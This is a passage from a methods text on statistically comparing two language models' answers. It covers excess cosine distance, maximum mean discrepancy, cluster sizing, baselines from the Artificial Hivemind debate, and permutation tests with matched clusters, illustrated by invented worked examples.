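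Without a within-model distance, a low similarity is hard to interpret. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) compared one person's answers to 44 questions about a research paper with those of four chatbots. The average similarity was 0.497, which the study attributes to a genuine divergence between the person and the chatbots. That may be right, but two people's answers might also have had a low similarity. An early comparison of the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did include a baseline. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* says the comparison found that answers from the same version disagreed with each other 2.8% and 7.0% of the time.

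The excess distance comes out too high if the program mistakenly compares each answer with itself as well as with the others, because this adds distances of zero to the within-model average. *Attention Kernels for Learning Maps Between Heavy-Tailed Measures* (2026) shows that with N samples, this multiplies the average by 1 − 1/N. With five answers, the average within-model distance falls from 0.14 to 0.112 in cluster 1 and from 0.32 to 0.256 in cluster 2. The excess distance then rises by less than a fifth in cluster 1, to 0.188, but triples in cluster 2, to 0.094. The mistake therefore inflates the scores most for topics on which answers vary most, which are the topics the subtraction was supposed to correct for.

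### Excess distance compares average answers

If the program scales every embedding to length 1, which leaves cosine distances unchanged, the cosine similarity of two embeddings a and b is a·b, the sum of the products of their entries. Let m be the average of all the embeddings a model could produce for a question, with m_A for model A and m_B for model B. If the answers are independent of each other, the expected distances are:

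between-model distance = 1 − m_A·m_B

within-model distance of A = 1 − m_A·m_A = 1 − |m_A|²

within-model distance of B = 1 − m_B·m_B = 1 − |m_B|²

Subtracting the average of the last two from the first gives:

excess = (|m_A|² + |m_B|²) / 2 − m_A·m_B = |m_A − m_B|² / 2

The expected excess distance is half the squared distance between the two models' mean embeddings. It is zero when the means are equal and cannot be negative, but a score computed from a few answers can fall slightly below zero by chance.

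*Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* uses the first line of this derivation as its distance between models, without subtracting anything. Two copies of the same model would therefore have a distance above zero whenever their answers vary. *Concentration bounds on response-based vector embeddings of black-box generative models* (2025) compares the mean embeddings and combines the results over all questions. If the embeddings have length 1, half the square of this combined measure is the average excess distance. But estimating the means from a few answers and putting them into the last formula repeats the programming mistake described above, because squaring an estimated mean multiplies each answer's embedding by itself.

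A model's mean embedding also depends on how consistent its answers are. Suppose model A's answers always have the embedding (1, 0), while half of model B's answers lie 60 degrees to one side of it and half lie 60 degrees to the other. B's mean is (0.5, 0), which points in the same direction as A's but is half as long. The between-model distance is 0.5, the within-model distances are 0 and 0.75, and the excess is 0.125. A cluster with this score could rank near the top even though neither model leans to one side overall.

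The investigator should therefore report the two within-model distances next to the excess. A large gap between the two distances suggests that one model is more consistent than the other, and this difference is sometimes the main thing to measure. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) compared models before and after the later stages of training to find out whether those stages narrow the range of ideas in their answers on 48 topics. It measured that range by the average cosine distance between keywords from the answers, so subtracting this distance would have removed the effect being studied.

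### Different answers with the same average

Two models can have equal means and still give very different answers. Returning to the question of abolishing a coin, let the first number in an embedding stand for neutral discussion and the second for the position taken, with positive values for abolishing the coin and negative values for keeping it:

| Model | Answers | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| A | half (0.5, 0.87), half (0.5, −0.87) | (0.5, 0) |
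| B | half (1, 0), a quarter (0, 1), a quarter (0, −1) | (0.5, 0) |

Model A always takes a side but includes some neutral discussion. Model B refuses to take a side half the time and otherwise argues for one side without reservation. The between-model distance and both within-model distances are all 0.75, so the excess is zero.

If two models have the same mean m, their within-model distances are also equal, since each is 1 − |m|². Such models can differ only in how their answers are spread out, and neither excess distance nor the average cosine distance between repeated answers will reveal that difference.

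A different measure, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), can catch them. It replaces cosine similarity with a kernel, which is another formula for the similarity of two embeddings. One common kernel is:

k(x, y) = e^(−|x − y|²)

Here |x − y| is the straight-line distance between the two embeddings. The kernel is 1 for identical embeddings and falls quickly towards 0 as they move apart. The squared MMD is then:

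MMD² = average k within A + average k within B − 2 × average k between A and B

In the example, the three averages are 0.525, 0.445 and 0.381, so MMD² is 0.525 + 0.445 − 2 × 0.381, or about 0.21. Two answers by model A have a 50% chance of being identical, but no answer by A is identical to one by B. The kernel gives near-identical pairs extra weight, so distant pairs don't cancel them out as they do with cosine similarity. With cosine similarity as the kernel, MMD² would be twice the excess distance, which is zero here.

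*Conditional Generative Moment-Matching Networks* (2016) states that, for a kernel that meets certain mathematical conditions, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is zero only if the two distributions are equal. Here, that means any given embedding is equally likely to come from either model. The result holds for the underlying distributions, but five answers per question give only a rough estimate for each question, so an investigator will have to average over the cluster.

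The choice of kernel determines which differences count. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) uses MMD to check whether a company that offers access to a language model is running the model it advertises. Its kernel counts the positions at which two answers differ. This works well for detecting that a model has been compressed, retrained or watermarked. But it also counts changes in wording, so it would be a poor kernel for finding topics on which two models make different claims. A kernel on embeddings is better for that, though it has the weaknesses of embeddings.

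Qiao and colleagues also used MMD, but to compare the distribution of token embeddings in a single answer from one model with that in a single answer from another. Because they had only one answer from each model, they could not measure how a model's answers to the same question vary.

A simpler remedy is to keep the excess formula and replace cosine distance with straight-line distance. In the example with equal means, the between-model distance is then 1.112 and the within-model distances are 0.866 and 0.957, which leaves an excess of 0.20. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) uses this approach to compare people's answers with a model's, prompt by prompt. Its measure, the energy distance, is twice the excess calculated this way. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) calculates energy distance from cosine distances by default, which would give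 zero in this example.

It is still reasonable to rank clusters first by excess cosine distance, because an investigator can read it directly as a difference between average answers. A second ranking by MMD or straight-line distance can add clusters that the first missed.

### How large to make the clusters

Averaging over a large cluster can hide a real difference on a few of its questions. Suppose 10 of a cluster's 100 questions have an excess distance of 0.30 and the other 90 have 0.02. The average is (10 × 0.30 + 90 × 0.02) / 100 = 0.048. This cluster would rank far below one where every question has an excess of 0.16, although the excess on those 10 questions is nearly twice as large. The median is even lower than the average, at 0.02.

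A cluster containing only those 10 questions would score 0.30. But smaller clusters help only if the questions that matter end up together. If the 10 questions were spread across ten clusters of 10, each cluster would still average 0.048.

Smaller clusters also have noisier scores. Suppose the measured excess for a single question is typically off by 0.10 because each model gave only a few answers. The average over 100 questions is typically off by 0.01, and the average over 10 questions by about 0.03. Among 100 clusters of 10 questions each, the largest overestimate would probably be about 0.08. A cluster with a true excess of 0.02 could therefore score 0.10, twice the score of the diluted cluster. An investigator who divides the questions more finely needs stricter checks on the highest-scoring clusters.

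Choosing the number of clusters doesn't fix their size. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) used k-means to sort prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on two models' answers, into 20 and then 50 topics. According to the paper, these topics are coarse and the prompts within them still vary. In the larger of its two datasets, the topics contained between 589 and 37,478 votes. When clusters differ this much in size, the small ones tend to be at both the top and the bottom of a ranking because their scores are the noisiest.

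An investigator can start with small clusters and merge the closest ones step by step. *Investigating Thematic Patterns and User Preferences in LLM Interactions using BERTopic* builds a tree of topics this way. The investigator could then calculate the excess distance at every level of the tree. If a small cluster about coins scores 0.30, and the score falls to 0.05 when that cluster merges with one about banking, the difference is probably specific to coins. If the score hardly changes, the models may differ on money in general.

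Listing each cluster's highest-scoring questions next to its average also helps, because it would show the 10 questions in the diluted cluster even though that cluster's average is low.

### Reading the top clusters

The pairs of answers that lie furthest apart in the top clusters are unusual by definition, so it is better to read, for each question, the answer closest to each model's mean and then a few pairs chosen at random. The answers closest to the mean show what each model typically writes, and the random pairs show how often it writes something else.

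Some of the lowest-ranked clusters are also worth reading, because two answers can stay on the same topic while interpreting the same facts differently. *Knowing Is Not Telling* (2026) makes this point in a study of GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 that measured embedding distances between Chinese and English answers to the same prompts. The researchers therefore assessed interpretation with a separate scoring guide and treated embedding distance only as supplementary evidence.

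### Median distances in a study of antisemitism detection

A variant of this comparison ranks models instead of topics. Patel, Mehta and Blackburn (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism*, asked eight open models whether Twitter posts were antisemitic and why. They used three forms of prompt: a direct question, a request to think step by step, and a detailed list of steps to follow. All eight models gave usable answers for 9,725 posts.

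For each pair of models, Patel and colleagues calculated the cosine distances between their answers and took the median. They then averaged each model's seven medians, one for every other model, to measure how far it was from the rest. Both step-by-step prompts produced larger averages than the direct question for every model. Llama 3.1 70B consistently had the smallest average, so its explanations were the closest to the others'.

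These medians are not excess distances, because the researchers set the temperature to zero and collected one answer per post, which left no within-model distance to subtract. Their formula also indexes the two models' answers separately, which suggests that they compared answers to different posts as well as answers to the same post. If so, part of every median reflects how much the posts differ. Each median also covers all the posts, so it could stay the same even if two models gave opposite explanations for a tenth of them.

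Patel and colleagues acknowledge that the answers may follow a set format and repeat parts of the original post. They describe the method as a first view of how models diverge and conclude that the detailed prompt brings out differences in style. That prompt asked for five steps, so the answers were longer and had more room for such differences. The larger distances are therefore weak evidence that the models reasoned differently about antisemitism.

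In a second analysis, the researchers divided each model's answers by the label the model had chosen, antisemitic or not, and compared 1,500 answers from each group. This is useful for studying one model, but it has the same drawback as clustering the answers for comparing two models. The models label posts differently, so their groups contain different posts.

The study also shows that comparing models only with each other misses posts that all the models label the same way but human annotators label differently. Patel and colleagues read 260 posts for which all eight models had chosen one label and the human annotators had chosen the other. About a quarter of these posts were quotations or news reports.

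### BehaviorBox: grouping text by which model predicts it better

*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) looks for differences in how well two models predict the same existing text, rather than in their answers to questions. It records the probability that each model assigns to every word, given the words before it. If model A gives the next word a probability of 0.6 and model B gives it 0.2, A predicts that word better. The text contained about 80 million words from websites, books, code, academic papers and Wikipedia.

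The program represents each word by 770 numbers. The first 768 are an embedding of the word in its context, and the last two are the probabilities from the two models. Two numbers among 770 would normally have little influence, so Tjuatja and Neubig scale them up until they make up 70% of the total magnitude. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to describe each list as a combination of a few patterns. It has 3,000 patterns and uses an average of 50 per word. Unlike k-means, it can assign a word to several groups at once.

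For each pattern, the program collects the words that match it most strongly, up to 50, and discards the pattern if there are fewer than 10. It keeps a pattern only if the median difference between the two models' probabilities is above 0.1, or if one model's probability is typically more than about 2.7 times the other's. The researchers then use a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to judge whether the words form a coherent group and to write a label. They use it again to check the label, and they correct or discard labels that don't fit.

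The groups are very specific. Comparing Llama 2 7B with its chat version produced, for example, one group of exclamation marks after emotional statements and another of the word "were" after "if you". The chat version was much worse at predicting the text overall, but it was better in 17 of the 26 groups. Llama 2 and OLMo 2, an open model from another developer, were almost equally good overall, yet comparing them produced the most groups. Two models can therefore have similar overall scores despite many differences, because the differences cancel out.

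Tjuatja and Neubig also checked whether the groups predict what the models write. They chose eight words or symbols from the comparison of Llama 2 13B with OLMo 2 13B and counted them in 500 freely generated texts from each model. Six of the eight were significantly more common in the texts of the model that had predicted them better. The check is valuable because the program used the probabilities both to form the groups and to select those with large differences, so some of the differences could have been due to chance.

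BehaviorBox is less useful for comparing positions. Many of its groups are about tabs, quotation marks and other formatting, and a model can be good at predicting an argument that it would never make. The method also needs each model's probabilities for a given text, which many companies don't provide. For comparing answers, it mainly shows that a group can be much narrower than a topic. For example, two models might differ only on questions that contain a false assumption, whatever their subject. Clustering by topic would spread those questions over many groups and make the difference in each one smaller.

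### The nearest published audit

Few published studies, if any, appear to compare exactly two named models by question cluster and excess distance. Kempf and colleagues compared two versions of Gemini, but they clustered written descriptions of the differences. *Propaganda AI* (2025) has the nearest design, but it compared five models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and a DeepSeek R1 model built on Qwen.

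The researchers combined each topic with three perspectives and wrote ten prompts for each of the 36 combinations. Every model answered all 360 prompts six times at a temperature of 0.7, giving 2,160 answers per model. GPT-4o-mini then grouped answers that had the same meaning, counting two answers as the same if each followed from the other. The program flagged a case when a model's six answers were consistent and the model disagreed with at least 60% of the other models, which meant at least three of the four.

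Like excess distance, this score uses consistency within a model and distance between models, but it combines them differently. It won't flag a model whose answers vary a lot, even if they all differ from the other models' answers, whereas subtracting the within-model distance would still leave a large excess. Grouping answers by whether they follow from each other is also closer to a test of disagreement than embedding distance. However, two answers that don't follow from each other may still both be right, and GPT-4o-mini judged answers that included those of GPT-4o, a larger model from the same family.

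The researchers chose the topics in advance, so this audit could find unexpected answers but not unexpected topics. The rule about disagreeing with most of the others also can't be applied to just two models. If they disagree, an investigator would need a third model or an outside source to find out which one is unusual.

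## How similar answers to one question are when their ideas differ

An investigator can't tell whether an average cosine similarity of 0.8 between two models' answers to a question is high without knowing how similar the answers would be if they had only the question in common. This comparison comes from a reference distribution, which is the set of similarities to expect if the effect under study were absent. In a dispute over a prize-winning paper, how striking a similarity of 0.8 looked depended on the choice of reference distribution.

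### The Artificial Hivemind study

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argued in *Artificial Hivemind* that language models give nearly the same answers even to questions with many good answers. (Liwei Jiang led this work; a different Jiang did the medical test of embeddings described earlier.) The paper won a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference, according to the University of Washington's computer science school (Allen School, 2026).

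The researchers took 26,070 open-ended requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and used 100 of them for the main experiment. They tested more than 70 models and reported 25 in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9, which gives 1,225 pairs of answers per model and request. The researchers embedded the answers with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and averaged the similarity of the pairs for each model and request. The average was above 0.8 for 79% of the combinations of model and request. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

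Some answers also shared exact wording. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" in descriptions of phone cases, and two Qwen models wrote the same nine-word motto for a self-help page.

A cosine similarity of 0.82 means that two embeddings are about 35 degrees apart. How much the texts have in common at that angle depends on the embedding model and the question, so the number is not a percentage of shared content. The Decoder's *Study warns AI could homogenize human creativity* reported a between-model similarity of 0.82 as "82 percent overlap" and described one model's repeated answers as "barely distinguishable".

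### Comparison with answers to other questions

As a baseline, Jiang and colleagues paired answers at random from the whole pool, so the answers in nearly every pair were to different questions. They reported similarities between 0.1 and 0.2 for these pairs.

Rylan Schaeffer and four colleagues at Stanford objected to this baseline in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*. Jiang and colleagues had privately shared answers from 43 of the original models with them. When they compared pairs of answers to different questions, the median similarity was about 0.11, and only about one pair in 2,000 exceeded 0.8.

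One of these pairs might be a blurb for an invented religion and an account of what would happen if the air contained twice as much oxygen. These share no topic, vocabulary or format. If two strangers each wrote a paragraph about abolishing a coin, the similarity would easily exceed 0.11, whatever they recommended. So if two models' answers to a question are more similar than unrelated answers, this shows only that the models stay on topic, not that they have the same ideas.

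A shared chatbot style does not explain much of the similarity on its own. Answers to different questions had a similarity of 0.111 when the same model wrote both and 0.109 when different models did. Style might still matter more when two answers are about the same topic. The researchers could not test this because they had no answers written by people.

### Pairs of answers with different ideas

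Schaeffer and colleagues proposed a more demanding baseline: pairs of answers to the same question that express different ideas. For example, one answer might compare time to a river and another to a thief who steals hours. They found such pairs in two ways. For all 50 questions, a program clustered the answers by their embeddings, and the researchers compared answers from different clusters. For 15 of the questions, a judge model, Claude Fable 5, labeled 100 answers per question with one core idea each, using only the answer's text.

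| Pairs compared | Median similarity | Share above 0.7 | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different questions | about 0.11 | not given | 0.05% |
| Same question, different clusters | 0.723 | 61% | 32% |
| Same question, different labeled ideas | 0.703 | 54% | 20% |

Two answers to the same question normally have a similarity of about 0.7 even when their ideas differ. This makes the between-model averages in the original study less striking. The lowest average, 0.71, is about what answers with different ideas would produce, while the highest, 0.82, is clearly above that level. The comparison is approximate because the averages and the 0.7 figure come from different sets of models and questions.

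Both ways of finding the floor have weaknesses. The clusters are based on the same embeddings as the similarities, so grouping nearby answers makes pairs from different clusters less similar, which lowers the floor. But if the program splits one idea into two clusters, some of the pairs will express the same idea, which raises it. The net effect is unknown. The judge model's labels don't use the embeddings, but they depend on how finely the model divides ideas. If it treated "a river that carries us away" and "a river that wears down stone" as separate ideas, the floor would rise. The two medians differ by only 0.02, which is reassuring.

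The similarity between answers with different ideas also varies by question. Its median was above 0.7 for 30 of the 50 questions with clusters and for 8 of the 15 with labels. A single cut-off is therefore too strict for some questions and too lenient for others. Schaeffer and colleagues found that pairwise similarity only modestly predicts whether two answers express the same idea, as does whether that similarity exceeds 0.8.

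### What survives the stricter baseline

Jiang and colleagues also tried min-p, a sampling method meant to vary answers more, and reported that 61.2% of pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. The share was 32% for pairs from different clusters and 20% for pairs with different labeled ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the convergence is real but smaller than the original baseline suggested.

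The ratio is less exact than it looks because its figures seem to count different things. The 20% and 32% are shares of single pairs from a pool of 43 models. The 61.2% comes from repeated answers by the same model and, judging by the set-up, counts the average for each question rather than single pairs. Averages vary less than pairs. If the similarities for one question were spread evenly from 0.72 to 0.92, their average of 0.82 would count as above 0.8, although 40% of the pairs would be below it. The ratio is therefore evidence that models repeat themselves, but it shows little about how often two different models have the same idea.

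*Artificial Hivemind* also compares different models directly. For each question, the researchers pooled 1,250 answers from 25 models and selected the 50 most similar to one another. These came from about eight models on average. If every model had its own distinct answers, all 50 would come from one model. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated that, at the other extreme, 50 answers drawn at random would come from about 21.9 models. Eight is closer to complete separation than to random mixing. But nobody has measured how many models the 50 most similar answers would come from if the 25 models had varied ideas.

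### One dominant metaphor

In the original paper's best-known example, Jiang and colleagues asked language models for a metaphor about time. They plotted the embeddings of the answers in two dimensions and saw two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

A flat plot discards most of the information in an embedding. For the 43 models' answers, Schaeffer and colleagues found that two dimensions captured only 18% to 19% of the variation. Three clustering methods applied to fuller versions of the embeddings found four, five and more than 40 clusters. The researchers also used Claude Fable 5 to label what each answer compared time to, allowing several labels per answer:

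| Comparison | 43 original models, 2,150 answers | 15 mostly newer models, 750 answers |
|---|---|---|
| River | 90.2% | 80.5% |
| Thief or pickpocket | 4.5% | 16.4% |
| Weaver | 3.3% | 13.6% |

The judge model relabeled 100 answers from each pool in a separate run, without the list of existing labels. The main comparison it identified in each answer was among the first run's labels for 96 of the older answers and all 100 of the newer ones. The two runs could still share biases.

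The labels show one dominant metaphor and many rare ones, which contradicts the description of two clusters but supports the claim that the answers are concentrated. The choice of time as the example also favoured that claim. When the researchers asked the 15 models for metaphors about 12 topics, each model's answers about time were more similar to each other than its answers about any other topic.

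An investigator comparing two models could make the same mistake. Two groups can be visible on a plot even when the models don't take two positions. An average similarity of 0.8 could come from slight rewordings of one idea, or from one common idea and several rare ones, so the investigator can't tell from the average how many ideas there are.

### More varied embeddings without clearly more ideas

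Because min-p had not made the answers much more varied, Jiang and colleagues concluded that developers need more general solutions at the training stage. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the failure of one sampling method is weak evidence about other remedies that leave the model unchanged. They tested five rewordings of the request for a metaphor on 12 topics and 15 models. In one rewording, they told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery.

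The poet wording raised the effective rank of the pooled answers, which estimates how many independent directions their embeddings spread in, from 43.7 to 120.2. But when the judge model labeled the ideas, the effective number of ideas, which counts common ideas more heavily than rare ones, rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, a difference that chance could explain. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of the answers that the judge could classify fell from 48% to about 35%. However, the share of answers that the judge could not classify rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%, which makes both results less certain.

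Embeddings can therefore become much more varied without a clear increase in the number of ideas, perhaps because the vocabulary and sentence structure change.

### The missing human answers

Neither study has a matched set of answers written by people. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human ratings and preferences, but these were judgments of the models' answers, so they cannot show whether people would have written more varied answers.

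Schaeffer and colleagues trace the comparison of time to a river back to the Greek philosopher Heraclitus. The models would be reproducing a human habit if 90% of people also chose a river, but they would be much narrower than people if only 30% did. The critics tried to collect human answers to three prompts online, but they suspected that language models had written most of the answers and did not use them as a baseline.

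Jiang and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, but they acknowledged in the original paper that embedding similarity may not capture the full range of creative variation.

Human answers are less important for comparing two models with each other. They would show whether either model's range of ideas is unusually narrow, but an investigator doesn't need them to find out whether the two models' ideas differ.

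### A score with three distances

Qiu and colleagues use a normalised score, N, to put different kinds of similarity on one scale. It combines the within-model distance, the between-model distance and the average distance between random pairs of answers:

N = (random − between) / (random − within)

If two answers by different models are no further apart than two answers by the same model, N is 1. If they are as far apart as a random pair, N is 0. For embeddings of whole answers, the calculation is:

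N = (0.895 − 0.176) / (0.895 − 0.101) = 0.719 / 0.794 ≈ 0.905

For the use of headers, it is:

N = (0.507 − 0.404) / (0.507 − 0.080) = 0.103 / 0.427 ≈ 0.24

The scores are averages over all 153 pairs of 18 models. Fifteen of the models come from five families (Gemma, Qwen, OLMo, GLM and Granite), with one release per family for each year from 2024 to 2026. The other three are small models from DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI. The researchers removed explicit instructions about style and format from the questions, because such instructions would have made the models' answers more alike.

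| Measure | Within | Between | Random | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings of whole answers | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| Sentence matching | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 |
| Shared runs of words (BLEU) | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 |
| Use of headers | 0.080 | 0.404 | 0.507 | 0.242 |
| Opening phrases | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.115 |
| Closing phrases | 0.100 | 0.304 | 0.327 | 0.101 |

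Qiu and colleagues conclude from these scores that models say similar things in different words, and the contrast was broadly the same across types of question. The evidence that models' answers differ in form is strong even without N. The distance for headers is five times as large between answers from different models as between answers from the same model. For shared runs of words, subtracting the distances from 1 gives an overlap of 0.163 for answers from the same model and 0.061 for answers from different models.

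The evidence for similar content is weaker because it depends on the random pairs. Qiu and colleagues drew 10,000 pairs from all questions and models, so most pairs answer different questions. The distance for these pairs, 0.895, is a similarity of 0.105, almost the same as the undemanding baseline in the Hivemind study. If the reference distance were instead 0.30, which is typical of different ideas in Schaeffer and colleagues' data, N would fall from 0.905 to (0.30 − 0.176) / (0.30 − 0.101), or about 0.62. The two studies used different embedding models, so this calculation is only illustrative, but it shows that the high score comes partly from comparing the answers with texts on unrelated subjects.

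N has the opposite problem for features that hardly depend on the question. Suppose two answers from the same model differ in their use of headers in 30% of pairs, answers from different models differ in 32%, and the topic makes no difference. Random pairs nearly always come from different models, so they would also differ in about 32%. N would be close to 0, although the models are almost alike in their use of headers. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that random pairs are not a strict upper limit for such features. They treat N as a relative ranking and report the raw distances next to it.

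N can also fall because each model repeats itself more, which reduces the within-model distance. The researchers therefore used the raw distances to measure changes over time. Between 2024 and 2026, within-model distances changed significantly on 22 of the 25 measures and fell on 17 of them, which means the models became more repetitive. Between-model distances changed significantly on 21 measures and rose on 14 of them, so on many measures the models also became less like one another.

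An average over 153 pairs of models does not show how similar the answers of any particular pair are. Most of the 18 models are small, and Qiu and colleagues caution that larger commercial systems may behave differently.

A separate experiment tracked only two series of models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, through successive stages of training. Their answers became more similar in content, as far as embeddings measure it. The embedding distance between them was 0.252 after training on example answers, 0.172 after training on preferences between answers, and 0.164 after a final stage of reinforcement learning. Some differences in form grew, however, and by the end the models differed more in their headers and in their opening and closing phrases. Each stage serves as a reference for the next, so the result does not depend on random pairs.

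### Finding the floor for two models

An investigator comparing two models can use the answers already collected to estimate how similar answers to one question are when their ideas differ. For a sample of questions in each cluster, a person or a judge model labels the main idea of every answer without knowing which model wrote it. The program then pairs answers to the same question and calculates the similarity within each pair, separately for pairs with the same idea and pairs with different ideas. Each pair should contain one answer from each model, since a model's own style could make its answers more alike.

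Here are invented results for two questions:

| Question | Different ideas | Same idea | All between-model pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should the country abolish its smallest coin? | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Write a metaphor about time | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

The models' answers are more similar on the coin question (0.80) than on the metaphor question (0.75), but the coin average is only just above its floor of 0.78. If each average is a mixture of pairs with the same idea and pairs with different ideas, the share with the same idea is (0.80 − 0.78) / (0.88 − 0.78), or 20%, for the coin and (0.75 − 0.62) / (0.87 − 0.62), or 52%, for the metaphor. So the models have more ideas in common on the metaphor question, even though their answers to it are less similar. When the answers are labeled, the investigator can count the matching ideas directly. The floor is useful for estimating the share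 among unlabeled answers to the same question or, more roughly, to similar questions in the cluster.

The excess distance can be calculated without a baseline of unrelated answers, but the floor helps to show how large it could reasonably be. In Schaeffer and colleagues' data, answers from different clusters were typically 0.277 apart, while repeated answers by one model to the metaphor prompts averaged 0.195 apart. If two models always had different ideas, these figures would give an excess of about 0.08. The excess would be somewhat larger if each model also kept to a single idea, since its own answers would then be closer together. An excess of 0.08 could therefore mean that the models have no ideas in common, even though it is small compared with the distance of about 0.9 between unrelated answers.

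These figures come mostly from creative requests, so an investigator shouldn't use them as the floor for questions about policy or medicine. What counts as an idea also depends on the purpose of the comparison. A judge model could label both the plain yes and the plain no about the coin "production cost", because that is the main argument in each. To find disagreements, the investigator should have the judge label the recommendation and the reason separately.

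## Checking a flagged cluster against matched clusters

Suppose the program flags a cluster of 40 questions about coins because its excess distance, 0.16, is one of the highest. The investigator could test whether the two models' answers about coins differ at all, or whether they differ more than the models' answers to comparable questions on other topics. The investigator could easily run the first test and report the result as if it came from the second.

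Geneticists face the same choice when they test whether a group of genes is linked to a disease. *Fifteen Years of Gene Set Analysis for High-Throughput Genomic Data* distinguishes self-contained tests, which look only at the genes in the group, from competitive tests, which check whether those genes are more strongly linked to the disease than genes outside the group. *Toward a gold standard for benchmarking gene set enrichment analysis* reports that two self-contained tests often flagged every group, while four competitive tests often flagged none.

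### Whether the answers differ at all

A permutation test addresses the self-contained question. If both models drew their answers from the same source, it wouldn't matter which answers were labeled "model A" and which "model B". The program therefore shuffles the labels many times and checks whether the real labels give an unusually large excess distance compared with the shuffled ones. It shuffles labels only among answers to the same question, since answers to different questions differ anyway.

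Take one question with two answers from each model. In this invented case, answers by the same model are 0.10 apart and answers by different models are 0.30 apart. There are three ways to divide the four answers into two pairs:

| Pairs | Between-pair distance | Within-pair distance | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 with A2, B1 with B2 (the real labels) | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| A1 with B1, A2 with B2 | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
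| A1 with B2, A2 with B1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.10 |

The real labels give the largest excess, but a random division would match it one time in three, so a single question is weak evidence. With 40 such questions, the average excess after shuffling would be about zero and would exceed 0.05 in only about one shuffle in a hundred, whereas the real average is 0.20. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give an excess at least as large as the real one, counting the real labels as one of the shuffles.

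This test nearly always detects a difference between two different models. *Model Equality Testing* reports a version that compares answers character by character. The researchers had 13 models continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia text and collected an average of 10 continuations per snippet from each model. The test detected the difference in every trial for every pair of models, except for some pairs within Meta's Llama family, where it succeeded about 75% of the time. The snippets didn't ask for an opinion, so the result doesn't show whether the models disagreed.

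The test can also detect much smaller changes. After the researchers briefly trained Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples of code, the test detected a change in its continuations of Wikipedia text more than half the time. For compressed or watermarked versions of a model, the median detection rate was 77.4%.

The test works well for its original purpose, checking commercial services. In summer 2024, 11 of 31 such services for Llama models gave answers that differed detectably from the published models' answers. One of Perplexity's services differed from the published Llama 3 8B about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Anyone comparing two models through outside services may therefore be measuring changes the services made. *DiFR* (2025) describes a later test that compares one answer per prompt from the service with about 100 from a trusted copy, but this test needs the probabilities that the trusted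 copy assigns to words.

Two models' answers remain distinguishable after rewording. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) trained a program to recognise which model had written an answer. The program did about as well after another model had paraphrased or translated the answers, and worse after that model had summarised them in one paragraph. The models must therefore differ in more than their choice of words, for example in how much detail they add.

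*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) applies a permutation test to embedding similarities. It treats a positive result as a detectable shift in meaning, which is too strong, because rewording an answer changes its embedding even when the meaning stays the same. It correctly warns that a negative result doesn't show that two sets of answers are the same.

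An investigator can make the test less sensitive to style by replacing the embeddings with labels for what each answer recommends. *AgentProv* (2026) uses a similar method to compare AI systems that choose between software tools, adding up the squared differences between the shares of choices each system gives to each tool. For the coin question, suppose model A recommends abolishing the coin in 70% of answers, keeping it in 20% and neither in 10%, and model B's shares are 40%, 50% and 10%. The sum is 0.3² + 0.3² + 0² = 0.18. The program can then shuffle the model labels as before. Differences in layout no longer affect the result unless they influence whoever labels the recommendations.

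An investigator can also allow for small differences. The null hypothesis in *Testing for LLM response differences* (2025) allows for changes to a question that don't affect its meaning. The investigator could apply this idea by asking one model the coin question in several wordings. If rewording the question moves the answers by 0.05 and switching to the other model moves them by 0.06, the difference between the models is hardly worth reporting, even if a permutation test detects it.

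### Building a matched cluster

A matched cluster, made up of similar questions on other topics, shows how far apart the two models' answers usually are on questions of that kind. Six properties matter most:

| Property to match | How it affects the comparison |
|---|---|
| Question type | A request for a judgment leaves more room for different answers than a request for a fact. |
| Length | One-word answers leave almost no room for differences in style. |
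| Expected format | If the question asks for a table, both models will probably use the same layout. |
| Refusal rate | Refusals are often short and formulaic, so they can be far from ordinary answers. |
| Within-model distance | Greater variation in each model's answers reduces the excess distance. |
| Number of questions | Averages over fewer questions are less reliable. |

Within-model distance affects the excess distance even after the program subtracts it. If both models have the same within-model distance w, and the angle between their mean embeddings is θ, the excess distance is (1 − w) × (1 − cos θ). At the same angle, a cluster with w = 0.14 has 1.72 times the excess distance of a cluster with w = 0.50 (0.86 / 0.50).

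The program matches each coin question to a question outside the cluster with the same type and expected format, choosing the one closest in length, refusal rate and within-model distance. It should skip topics close to the flagged one, such as banknotes, because the same difference may extend to them. It must also ignore between-model distance, because matching on it would remove any difference the check could find. It should not search only unflagged clusters, because those were selected for low scores and would make the flagged cluster look more unusual than it is.

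The investigator then runs the identical procedure on both groups, with the same number of answers per question, the same settings and the same embedding model. Suppose the matched questions are about library fines, bus fares and school uniforms:

| | Coins | Matched questions, case 1 | Matched questions, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess distance | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
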